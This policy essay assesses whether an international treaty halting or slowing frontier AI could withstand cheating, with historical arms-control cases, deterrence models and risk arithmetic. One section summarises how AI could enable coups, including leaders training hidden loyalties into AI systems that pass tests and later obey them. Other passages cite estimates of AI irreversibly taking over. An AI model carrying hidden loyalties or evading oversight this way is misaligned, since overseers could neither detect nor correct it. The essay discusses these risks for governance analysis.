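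An attack on a nuclear power is far more dangerous. A government whose territory is under attack may well break its promise not to retaliate. Suppose a leader thinks that a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that bombing it would halve the danger. The attack removes five percentage points of risk, so it makes sense only if it has less than a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. A leader who put the danger at 90 per cent would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of war. If the intelligence about the site had only a 50 per cent chance of being right, both limits would halve. MIRI's threat against a great power is therefore believable mainly if world leaders have come to share MIRI's fears.

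Many sceptics doubt that anyone would carry out such threats against a great power. They note that when Russia invaded Ukraine, other governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons but not their own troops. Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody thought that war threatened humanity's survival, and that governments would take greater risks if they believed a secret AI project did. The reply is reasonable, but few governments yet believe that AI poses such a threat, and Scher names political will as the most obvious thing the plan lacks. Until that changes, a great power considering cheating can probably ignore the threat of bombing. It would worry more about losing chips and trade, and about what its rival would do next.

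### Restarting when a rival is caught

A state can also respond to cheating by resuming its own development. It can do this without anyone's permission and without attacking anyone, and doing so removes much of the lead the cheat hoped to gain. This response makes sense mainly between the leading powers, because restarting the American–Chinese race over a small holdout's violation would do far more harm than the holdout could.

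A restart is quick only if a country still has the chips, staff and models it needs. A regime that capped training but left data centres running would keep most of these in place. Under a long halt, researchers would move to other work, and the hardwired pause would eventually leave few training chips. But a cheat would also have less to work with if there were fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

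Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement by how quickly a restart could happen under each. In the first, the security processors only verify what the chips are doing, and any government can break the rules if it accepts that others will see. In the second, the chips cannot run forbidden work, and nobody can change their rules without the signatures of the major powers.

The second kind may be worse if one side finds a way round the restrictions, even though it sounds safer. The cheat can then use its chips freely while everyone else's are still restricted. It can also withhold the signature needed to unlock the other chips, so its rivals have to learn to break the restrictions on their own. Under an agreement that relies on verification, the honest side can restart as soon as it detects the breach.

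A simple model shows how much this matters. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning a race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating does not pay as long as:

W × (1 − d) × w < 1

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Cheating pays only if the cheat's chance of winning (w) exceeds |
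|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Two equal rivals that restart together each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. In the last row, that chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile, so even an instant restart would not deter a cheat. Aarne and Petrie consider the second row reasonable. In that row, a cheat would need odds of about three to one in its favour, which they think fast detection would make very unlikely.

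The model is too optimistic in treating losing as being as bad as catastrophe, which means the honest side never has a reason to hold back. In Gan's model, by contrast, the threat to restart is no longer credible once the risk is high enough, and a cheat that saw less danger could exploit this. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that this makes cheating somewhat more tempting.

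Aarne and Petrie also see advantages in built-in restrictions. Under an agreement that relies on verification, the compute overhang could turn a single breach into a sudden and very dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules would slow the agreement's collapse. Such chips would also be safer if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie did not find that very plausible in April 2025. After a small breach, the parties might avoid a race altogether if the offender temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections.

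A slow restart can matter more than slow detection, as the earlier estimate for a covert project with 500,000 chips shows. At a fourteenth of the open pace, the project makes less progress in two years than open development makes in two months. Once exposed, though, the cheat can run all its legal chips at full speed. If its rival takes two months to restart, the cheat's total lead is a little under four months. If the restart takes six months because the rival has to unlock its chips, the lead is nearly eight months.

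## What happened to cheats and holdouts under earlier treaties

Governments have limited weapons by treaty for more than a century, and several have cheated on a large scale. Four facts about each case are relevant to the objection: whether anyone inspected, how long the cheating went undetected, whether the cheating government overtook those that complied, and whether it gained a lasting advantage.

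### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons is the strongest case for the objection. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain, which had already given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, therefore banned the weapons but provided no way to check compliance.

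The Soviet leadership signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without intending to comply. A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, it had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Communist Party's ruling Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and reportedly thought the leadership would pay for a weapon but not for medicines.

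Fear helped persuade Soviet officials to back the plan. They distrusted Nixon's announcement, and the KGB told scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. American agencies had encouraged this belief by sending false messages through a double agent until mid-1971, although Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision. Inspecting American laboratories might have reassured the officials who were afraid, but probably not the scientists who wanted the money.

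*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the programme's staff at 65,000. Most worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology business. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that civilian work was never much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. Seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

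By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, and its scientists had used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. That put it far ahead of the countries that had stopped. But its usable stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains, and the bombers that would have carried them could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads.

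The West learned the scale of the programme only after about 18 years, despite a warning in 1979. Workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter and did not replace it, and anthrax spread over the neighbourhood. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a Soviet figure of 66 deaths and a witness estimate of about 105. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous that year. Western governments had closed intelligence desks and let their experts leave after 1972, so the unverified treaty did harm by making the honest side less watchful.

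In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading laboratory, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military laboratories, but the talks on those visits had broken down by 1996. The three main military sites were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

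The Soviet Union overtook the countries that complied and kept its lead for nearly two decades, but it gained almost nothing. Researchers still do not know exactly how it planned to use its biological weapons, though many of the former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the target. The programme was still intact when the state collapsed. The lead was not decisive partly because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state that fell behind in AI might not have such a deterrent.

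The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, so there is no routine way to settle new accusations. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports an American assessment that North Korea has a national offensive biological weapons programme. The Washington Times (2025) also describes American concerns about Russia, Iran and China.

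### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the members without weapons. Five countries show how cheats and holdouts have fared:

| Country | Position under the NPT | Inspection at the time | How long the work went unseen | Result |
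|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Member | Declared sites only | About 10 years | No bomb; inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 war |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | Very limited until 1992 | Inspectors found signs within about a year of starting full inspections | About 60 warheads |
| Iran | Member | Declared sites only | About 18 years, until 2002–03 | No known bomb |
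| Libya | Member | Declared sites only | Intelligence agencies were watching before Libya admitted it in 2003 | Gave up the programme |
| South Africa | Outside until 1991 | Three civilian facilities | Others suspected it from 1977; South Africa confirmed it in 1993 | Built seven devices and dismantled them |

Iraq escaped notice because inspectors checked only what it had declared. Much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's known nuclear research centre (Baute, 2004, *Timeline Iraq*). Even after a decade, Iraq still faced "significant hurdles" to finishing a first device, according to findings published by the Acronym Institute. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

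After Iraq lost the 1991 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site, person or document. Iraq obstructed them and secretly destroyed equipment and records, but by early 1994 no weapons-usable nuclear material remained in the country. The United States later falsely accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear programme. In March 2003 the inspectors reported finding no evidence of this, but the United States invaded anyway.

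Thorough inspection can also miss things. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had none. An AI regime could likewise miss violations or make false accusations, and a false accusation could restart a race even though nobody had cheated.

North Korea is the only state that joined the NPT, cheated and built a bomb. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* shows that North Korea joined in 1985 but that its full inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. Inspections began that May and soon pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium plants in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal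 from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had known of the danger for more than ten years but did not use force, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

North Korea has not overtaken any power that matters to it. DW reports that it may have about 60 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate the world total at 12,187. But its weapons give it a lasting advantage by making an invasion far more dangerous. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. Nobody can prove that nuclear weapons would have prevented either attack, but a leader deciding whether to keep an AI agreement would remember both cases.

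South Africa did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it built its weapons before joining. It destroyed them in secret, then invited inspectors in and granted all their requests to visit sites. Kelley notes that the IAEA still took until 2010 to conclude formally that it had accounted for all the country's nuclear material. A count of AI chips would have to be much faster to be useful, even in a cooperative country.

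### The treaty and American protection

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power did far more to limit the spread than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since four of the nine acquired their weapons after the treaty. Most American allies didn't build nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, while Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. The article adds that most South Koreans now want nuclear weapons because they too are unsure of American support.

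American protection clearly mattered. When a defector exposed Taiwan's secret weapons work in 1988, Washington had enough influence to shut it down. But three of the four newcomers, Israel, India and Pakistan, never signed the NPT. Their arsenals show that a treaty cannot bind states outside it, but they are not evidence that members ignore it. American guarantees also don't explain every success. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants.

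The critics' argument is most worrying for an agreement between the United States and China. Washington can promise to defend South Korea against its neighbours, but it cannot credibly promise to protect China from American AI. Beijing would have to get reassurance from inspections and its own ability to restart. For smaller countries, a guarantee from one of the two leaders could be as valuable as it was for America's allies.

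### Warships, chemical weapons and CFC-11

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the number and size of warships. They did not provide for inspections, and governments reported their own ships' tonnage. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, at least 1,000 tons too low, and then had to rebuild them because they were top-heavy and their hulls were weak. Britain learned that an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, was well over the 10,000-ton limit only when an explosion forced the ship into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936.

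These violations brought small advantages. Japan made its real attempt to get ahead after lawfully leaving the treaties at the end of 1936, when it was free to build the two largest battleships in history. American aircraft sank both, and American shipyards far outbuilt Japan's during the war. The treaty limits slowed an expensive competition for 14 years but did not remove the reasons for it.

Syria cheated despite inspections. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but had not declared everything. International investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The US government listed Syria among four countries that had failed to uphold their commitments under the convention (Rosa Hernández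 and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

The hidden weapons did not put Syria ahead of any major power, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, fell in 2024. But exposure did not stop the attacks. Russia protected Syria with its veto in the Security Council, and American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did limited damage. Under an AI agreement, a great power could likewise shield a cheat it considered useful.

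The case of CFC-11 ended much better. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing this chemical by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

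The wind carried the evidence across the border, so no inspector was needed to find the cheating. It still took about six years to notice and another year to trace. The cheats were also private companies, and their government had little reason to defend them once other countries knew. An AI regime could probably deal with a company in the same way, but not with a great power's own project.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals between members and countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, which gives some support to the plan to withhold chips from holdouts. But CFC-11 had substitutes, and a state that wants military dominance may see no substitute for AI.

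### How long agreements last

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. The inspections stopped after nine years, in March 2020, because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to an American report quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, the loss of inspections left "significant gaps" in what the United States could monitor.

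The Iran nuclear deal failed sooner. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and *U.S. Reports on Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes how it kept adding to its stocks. This history fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's expectation that the United States would honour a treaty and its rival would cheat.

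Iran had done secret nuclear work, much of it decades ago, according to an inspectors' report covered in the Algemeiner's *Damning IAEA Report Spells Out Past Secret Nuclear Activities in Iran*. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Yeshiva World's *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran’s Nuclear Sites* reports that this was enough for as many as ten weapons.

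Inspectors have not entered the key sites since the bombing, and what happened to the uranium is unknown. An interim deal in June 2026 provided for IAEA supervision. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors' only access by mid-November was a September visit to the Bushehr power plant. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* adds that the agency does not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan is.

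Kelley writes that American bombing in 1998 convinced Iraq that it was better off without inspectors, who stayed out for four years. After an attack on one suspicious data centre, the attackers could likewise lose access to every other data centre in the country. MIRI's draft treats force as a last resort, and these cases are a strong reason to keep it one. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, counted six wars between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

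Some past agreements between rivals have lasted at least as long as a ten-year slowdown like Plan A's would, but the slowdown's inspections would have to continue for as long as its limits did. MIRI wants a halt lasting several decades, which is closer to the NPT's 56 years so far. The NPT has survived partly because it requires little of the strongest powers, which would have to give up the most under an AI halt.

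### What carries over to AI

A late nuclear cheat starts far behind and usually stays there, because the leading powers keep their arsenals. North Korea's first 60 warheads do not help it build the next 60 much faster. But AI progress may compound, and if a regime has halted the leading developers, a cheat that starts close behind can pass them. The nuclear record is therefore more reassuring about a regime that lets legal AI keep advancing than about one that stops it.

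McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that governments can monitor nuclear and similar weapons because the components are often scarce, expensive or hard to move. They say that checking AI would require deep access to models and data, which companies and governments would refuse to give. They overstate the difference, because advanced chips are scarce too, even in China after years of smuggling, and inspectors can count them without seeing any model. Their point that the cost of training is falling rapidly is stronger, because bomb-makers still need kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

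Software is also easy to copy. Libya had drawings for a nuclear bomb that Western intelligence knew nothing about until Libya handed them over, but they were of little use without enriched uranium. A state that stole the weights of a powerful model would need only a modest number of chips to run it. Nuclear inspectors can also find microscopic traces of uranium on surfaces long after the work has stopped, whereas a training run leaves no comparable residue once its operators have erased the records.

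The Soviet biological programme resembles a covert AI project more closely in that equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, just as the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, but in a closed state its first important defector came forward only after 18 years. A hidden AI laboratory might need only a few hundred staff, so a regime should not count on a whistleblower to expose it within months. However, an AI regime built around chips would include inspections and control over equipment, neither of which the Soviet programme faced.

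The average time to discovery of past cheating is too low because it includes only the cases that somebody discovered. Some violations may be continuing, and others may have ended without a trace. South Africa's nuclear arsenal, though lawful, might have disappeared that way if its government had kept silent. The missing cases are unlikely to include a state that used a secret lead to dominate the world, because everyone would have noticed. The record is therefore better evidence that past cheats did not gain dominance than that cheating was rare.

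Past treaties are also a biased sample. If Coe and Vaynman are right that rivals sign only when inspection can be both thorough enough and safe enough, then agreements that looked too hard to verify were mostly never signed. A strict limit on AI could be one of those, in which case judging it by past treaties would make its prospects look better than they are.

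## When a ruthless actor controls the regime

A regime could catch every cheat and still put a ruthless actor ahead if that actor runs it. The actor could use the limits to hold back rivals while avoiding them itself. Better inspection can make this more dangerous because it gives the people in charge more power to abuse.

### How the governing states could favour themselves

A ruthless actor's simplest method is to exempt itself from the rules. Governments often exempt their armed forces from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty with the same exemption would restrain companies while the states with the largest security budgets built the most dangerous systems.

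In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could exempt activities judged safe, such as medical technology, even from the ban on large training runs. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could each veto an exemption, so neither could openly exempt only itself. But the vetoes would not stop them from agreeing to accept each other's "safe" projects, which would let both move ahead while other countries remained restricted.

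The American and Chinese governments would also set policy, appoint the head of the technical body and pay for its work. Other states could join the Council's discussions only as members or by invitation. Because inspectors from both countries would have to approve any medium-sized training run, either government could block one in France or Brazil and claim safety as the reason.

A council without vetoes might be fairer, but the great powers would probably not join it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and allowed no country to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, which American allies could outvote at the United Nations, rejected the plan.

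Inspection gives those in charge another advantage. Before a monitored run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. Staff would work under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But the body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Over several years, the two governments could learn the methods of every serious developer in the world. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The stolen methods would be most useful to a government that had also exempted its own project.

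### One rule under different legal systems

A rule can also favour the ruthless because some governments apply it more strictly than others. An American company that broke the limits would risk exposure by employees, reporters and courts. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to move private chips into monitored sites by compulsory purchase. Owners could contest this in court, which could slow compliance. A state that controls its courts could move the chips faster, but it could also quietly let a favoured company keep some.

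China's record supports part of this worry. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party, and they have enforced AI rules selectively, often in short campaigns. During a national drive against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. That changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Beijing can evidently enforce a rule it cares about, but it might not enforce one that it wants only other countries to follow.

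International inspectors already work alongside Chinese regulators at civil nuclear plants, so foreign access can partly make up for the regulators' lack of independence. The United States would need such inspection too, because its courts can do little about a secret military project if nobody brings a case.

### When insiders seize a central project

Some plans would eventually put the most advanced AI work into a single project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project among the conditions that might allow governments to lift the proposed halt. Whoever controlled such a project might control much more than AI.

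Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that the governing board of an AGI project could in effect become a world government without anyone choosing it as one. A project that built a controllable AGI would have to decide whose instructions the system followed, and the obvious choice would be its own board. If the AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army of machines and disarm other states. The argument depends on fast, concentrated progress. If competitors caught up within months, the board would have much less power.

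A small group could also take the project from its board. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a seizure of power easier, even in an established democracy:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse.
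- A project's leaders could train hidden loyalties into AI systems, which would pass their tests and later act for those leaders after an army had adopted them.
- A few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

How much a global regime would add to these dangers depends on its type. A halt at today's level would make all three harder, because current AI cannot replace an army. Plan A would let AI match the most brilliant humans by the mid-2030s, so the means for a coup could exist while the regime was in force. Keeping several companies at the frontier would provide a check that a single project would lack, since a plotter in one company would face equally capable AI in the others.

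Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western efforts would probably do harm because it would concentrate power. Another Forethought paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favours an international project but lists concentrated power among its main drawbacks. A regulator that can refuse a training run is less worrying than either kind of project because it doesn't own the resulting AI.

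### Why Bostrom thinks strong policing may be necessary

The best-known case for accepting such dangers is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that such technologies exist and would make devastation extremely likely if two features of the present world persisted: states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and no authority can reliably stop states from acting against the common interest.

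Bostrom's different kinds of black ball need different remedies. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a tiny fraction of people would do it, and no punishment would deter them all. Governments would have to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour and officers respond. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

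Other black balls instead give powerful states an incentive to act dangerously. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a possible example, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to a competitor willing to take greater risks. Surveillance of ordinary citizens does little to prevent this, and stronger control at home might make conflict between states worse. The remedy is a global authority that can make states keep their agreements.

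As long as frontier AI takes thousands of chips, it is the second kind of problem, and inspectors can watch data centres and leave homes alone. But if better methods ever make it possible to train a catastrophic model on a home computer, the only regime that could still work would resemble the Panopticon. Limits on research into such methods therefore protect privacy as well as safety, although they restrict researchers' freedom. Some people already object to the milder regime, including one reader of the AI Futures Project's plan who found constant monitoring of all compute by Washington and Beijing at least as frightening as superintelligence.

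Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority punish people who live unusually. He also worries that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never permit an alternative. Even a surveillance system that officials kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a later ruler to switch on. But he thinks a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic.

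The paper takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. It also accepts that a dominant superpower could stabilise the world by force. A ruler need not be just or legitimate to prevent devastation, so accepting the whole argument does not by itself answer the objection that the ruler may be ruthless.

### Caplan's warning about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the remedy could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. On the economics website Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

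Caplan argues that a totalitarian system survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them or fall behind, and that contact weakens its future leaders' faith. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its officials would see no better example. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem. AI systems that kept following a founder's instructions after the founder's death might solve it.

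In a chapter quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admits the figure involves guesswork, and it does not assume that governments have set up an AI regime. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for uniting the world.

Caplan's warning applies only partly to an AI agreement. The United States and China would keep separate armies, economies and political systems, and would remain rivals in everything else. But the agreement would remove some of the pressure his argument relies on, because a repressive state could no longer fall behind in frontier AI.

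Caplan's comparison also depends on how dangerous AI is. In 2008 he doubted that AI threatened anyone's life more than air travel did. If so, almost no global authority would be worth the risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent can accept everything he says about succession and still want a treaty.

### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with every kind of capture:

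| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Secret exemptions and loose enforcement at home | The inspecting governments may collude |
| Several centres of authority | Capture of one council or project | Vetoes can also block necessary action |
| Narrow powers | Use of AI monitoring for spying or political control | Officials may stretch the rules in an emergency |
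| Expiry or review dates | Temporary powers that become permanent | The limits may lapse while the danger remains |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A coup by a project's leaders | Auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |

Mutual inspection is the most developed of these, because the United States and China would want it anyway. Adding inspectors from other countries would make collusion harder, because they would witness any attempt by the two countries to exempt each other's projects. Those inspectors would need access to military sites, where governments would resist them most.

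Dividing authority works best when those who share it have different interests. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to operate only with the consent of several independent parties, and to show each official only the information a decision requires. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that several institutions share the strongest AI systems and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Forethought proposes that several democratic governments control an AGI project, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It would fix each country's share of the votes, because a country might otherwise multiply its electorate by creating digital citizens and take over.

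In a survey of 24 countries cited by Forethought, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. That is a reason to favour democracies when deciding who votes, but China would see a project run only by democracies as the captured regime it fears. Forethought therefore proposes offering outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It says that without these, outsiders might steal the model or attack the project.

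Time limits are the easiest protection to adopt. Under MIRI's draft, emergency changes to the technical limits expire after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so the head of the technical body cannot make them permanent alone. The agreement as a whole has no fixed end, because it is meant to last until AI is safe to develop. Forethought prefers an interim arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. If the governing body's term expired, members could keep the cap on training in force while they replaced the council.

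### Whether a race would be worse

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, because it gathers chips in fewer places, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of this, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the AI obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would prevent that and give governments time to prepare.

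The argument is good, but MIRI's other beliefs weaken it. A superintelligence can make someone a dictator only if that person can control it, and MIRI expects that nobody could. Suppose that half of all races in which someone keeps control end in a lasting dictatorship. If the chance of keeping control is 90 per cent, a race has a 45 per cent chance of ending that way. If the chance of keeping control is 5 per cent, the chance of dictatorship is 2.5 per cent, because most races end in catastrophe instead. This argument for a treaty is therefore strongest for people who are more hopeful than MIRI about controlling AI.

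The regime's own risk grows with time. These invented rates show the chance that someone captures it:

| Chance of capture each year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Even the worst figure here is below the 45 per cent for a race that someone can control. Capture would also be easier to reverse than a victory in the race. A faction that took over a body for counting chips would hold no superintelligence, and the other great power would still have its army and could leave the agreement. However, somebody will presumably build superintelligence after the halt, so the risk of dictatorship in that period should also count against the regime. If the agreement has put the world's chips under the control of a few officials and driven independent developers out of business, that later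 risk could be higher than it is now.

MIRI's comparison also assumes that the race has one winner. If several companies and countries stayed within a few months of each other, and no lead kept growing, none could easily dominate the rest. A treaty that replaced them with one authority would then increase the danger of dictatorship. But if AI soon automates AI research and the first developer to achieve this pulls away, a treaty that keeps at least two independent powers able to inspect and resist each other is safer than the race.

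## Whether the regime lowers total risk

An agreement that somebody breaks may be more dangerous than an open race, while one that holds may be much safer. Let R be the chance of catastrophe without a regime, H the chance if the regime holds, and K the chance if somebody breaks it. If p is the chance that somebody breaks it, the total risk under the regime is (1 − p)H + pK. As long as K is greater than H, the regime lowers risk if:

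p < (R − H)/(K − H)

Suppose R is 25 per cent, H is 5 per cent and K is 50 per cent. The threshold is then 20/45, or about 44 per cent. A regime with a 40 per cent chance of failing would still lower the total risk slightly, from 25 to 23 per cent, even though its failure would double the risk.

These numbers are illustrative. The table keeps H at 5 per cent and shows the highest chance of failure at which the regime still lowers risk:

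| Risk without a regime (R) | K = 30% | K = 50% | K = 75% | K = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 25% | 80% | 44% | 29% | 21% |
| 50% | Any | Any | 64% | 47% |
| 75% | Any | Any | Any | 74% |

Someone who thinks a race is fairly safe should demand a very reliable regime, while someone who thinks a race is as likely as not to end in catastrophe can accept one that fails often. Where the table has "Any", a broken regime is no worse than a race, which could be true if the years of agreement produced safety research that everyone used afterwards.

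K is an average over several kinds of failure. Suppose in half of all failures, cheating is caught early and the race resumes, with a risk of 25 per cent. In another 30 per cent, the regime collapses into a faster race, with a risk of 45 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, a hidden project gains a decisive lead, with a risk of 70 per cent. K is then 40 per cent and the threshold is 57 per cent. A critic who considers only the hidden project would set K at 70 per cent and get a threshold of 31 per cent.

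H has to include the danger that a ruthless actor captures the regime. It also has to include whatever happens after the limits end, because a regime that only postpones the same race does not reduce the risk.

### Figures for a race and for slower development

Nobody can measure these risks, so the available figures are judgements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In its worked example, going through that period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Under safety-case rules, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 per cent a month. In the example, such rules could cut the chance of a takeover to around 40 per cent while keeping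 the United States ahead of China. The group chose the numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them.

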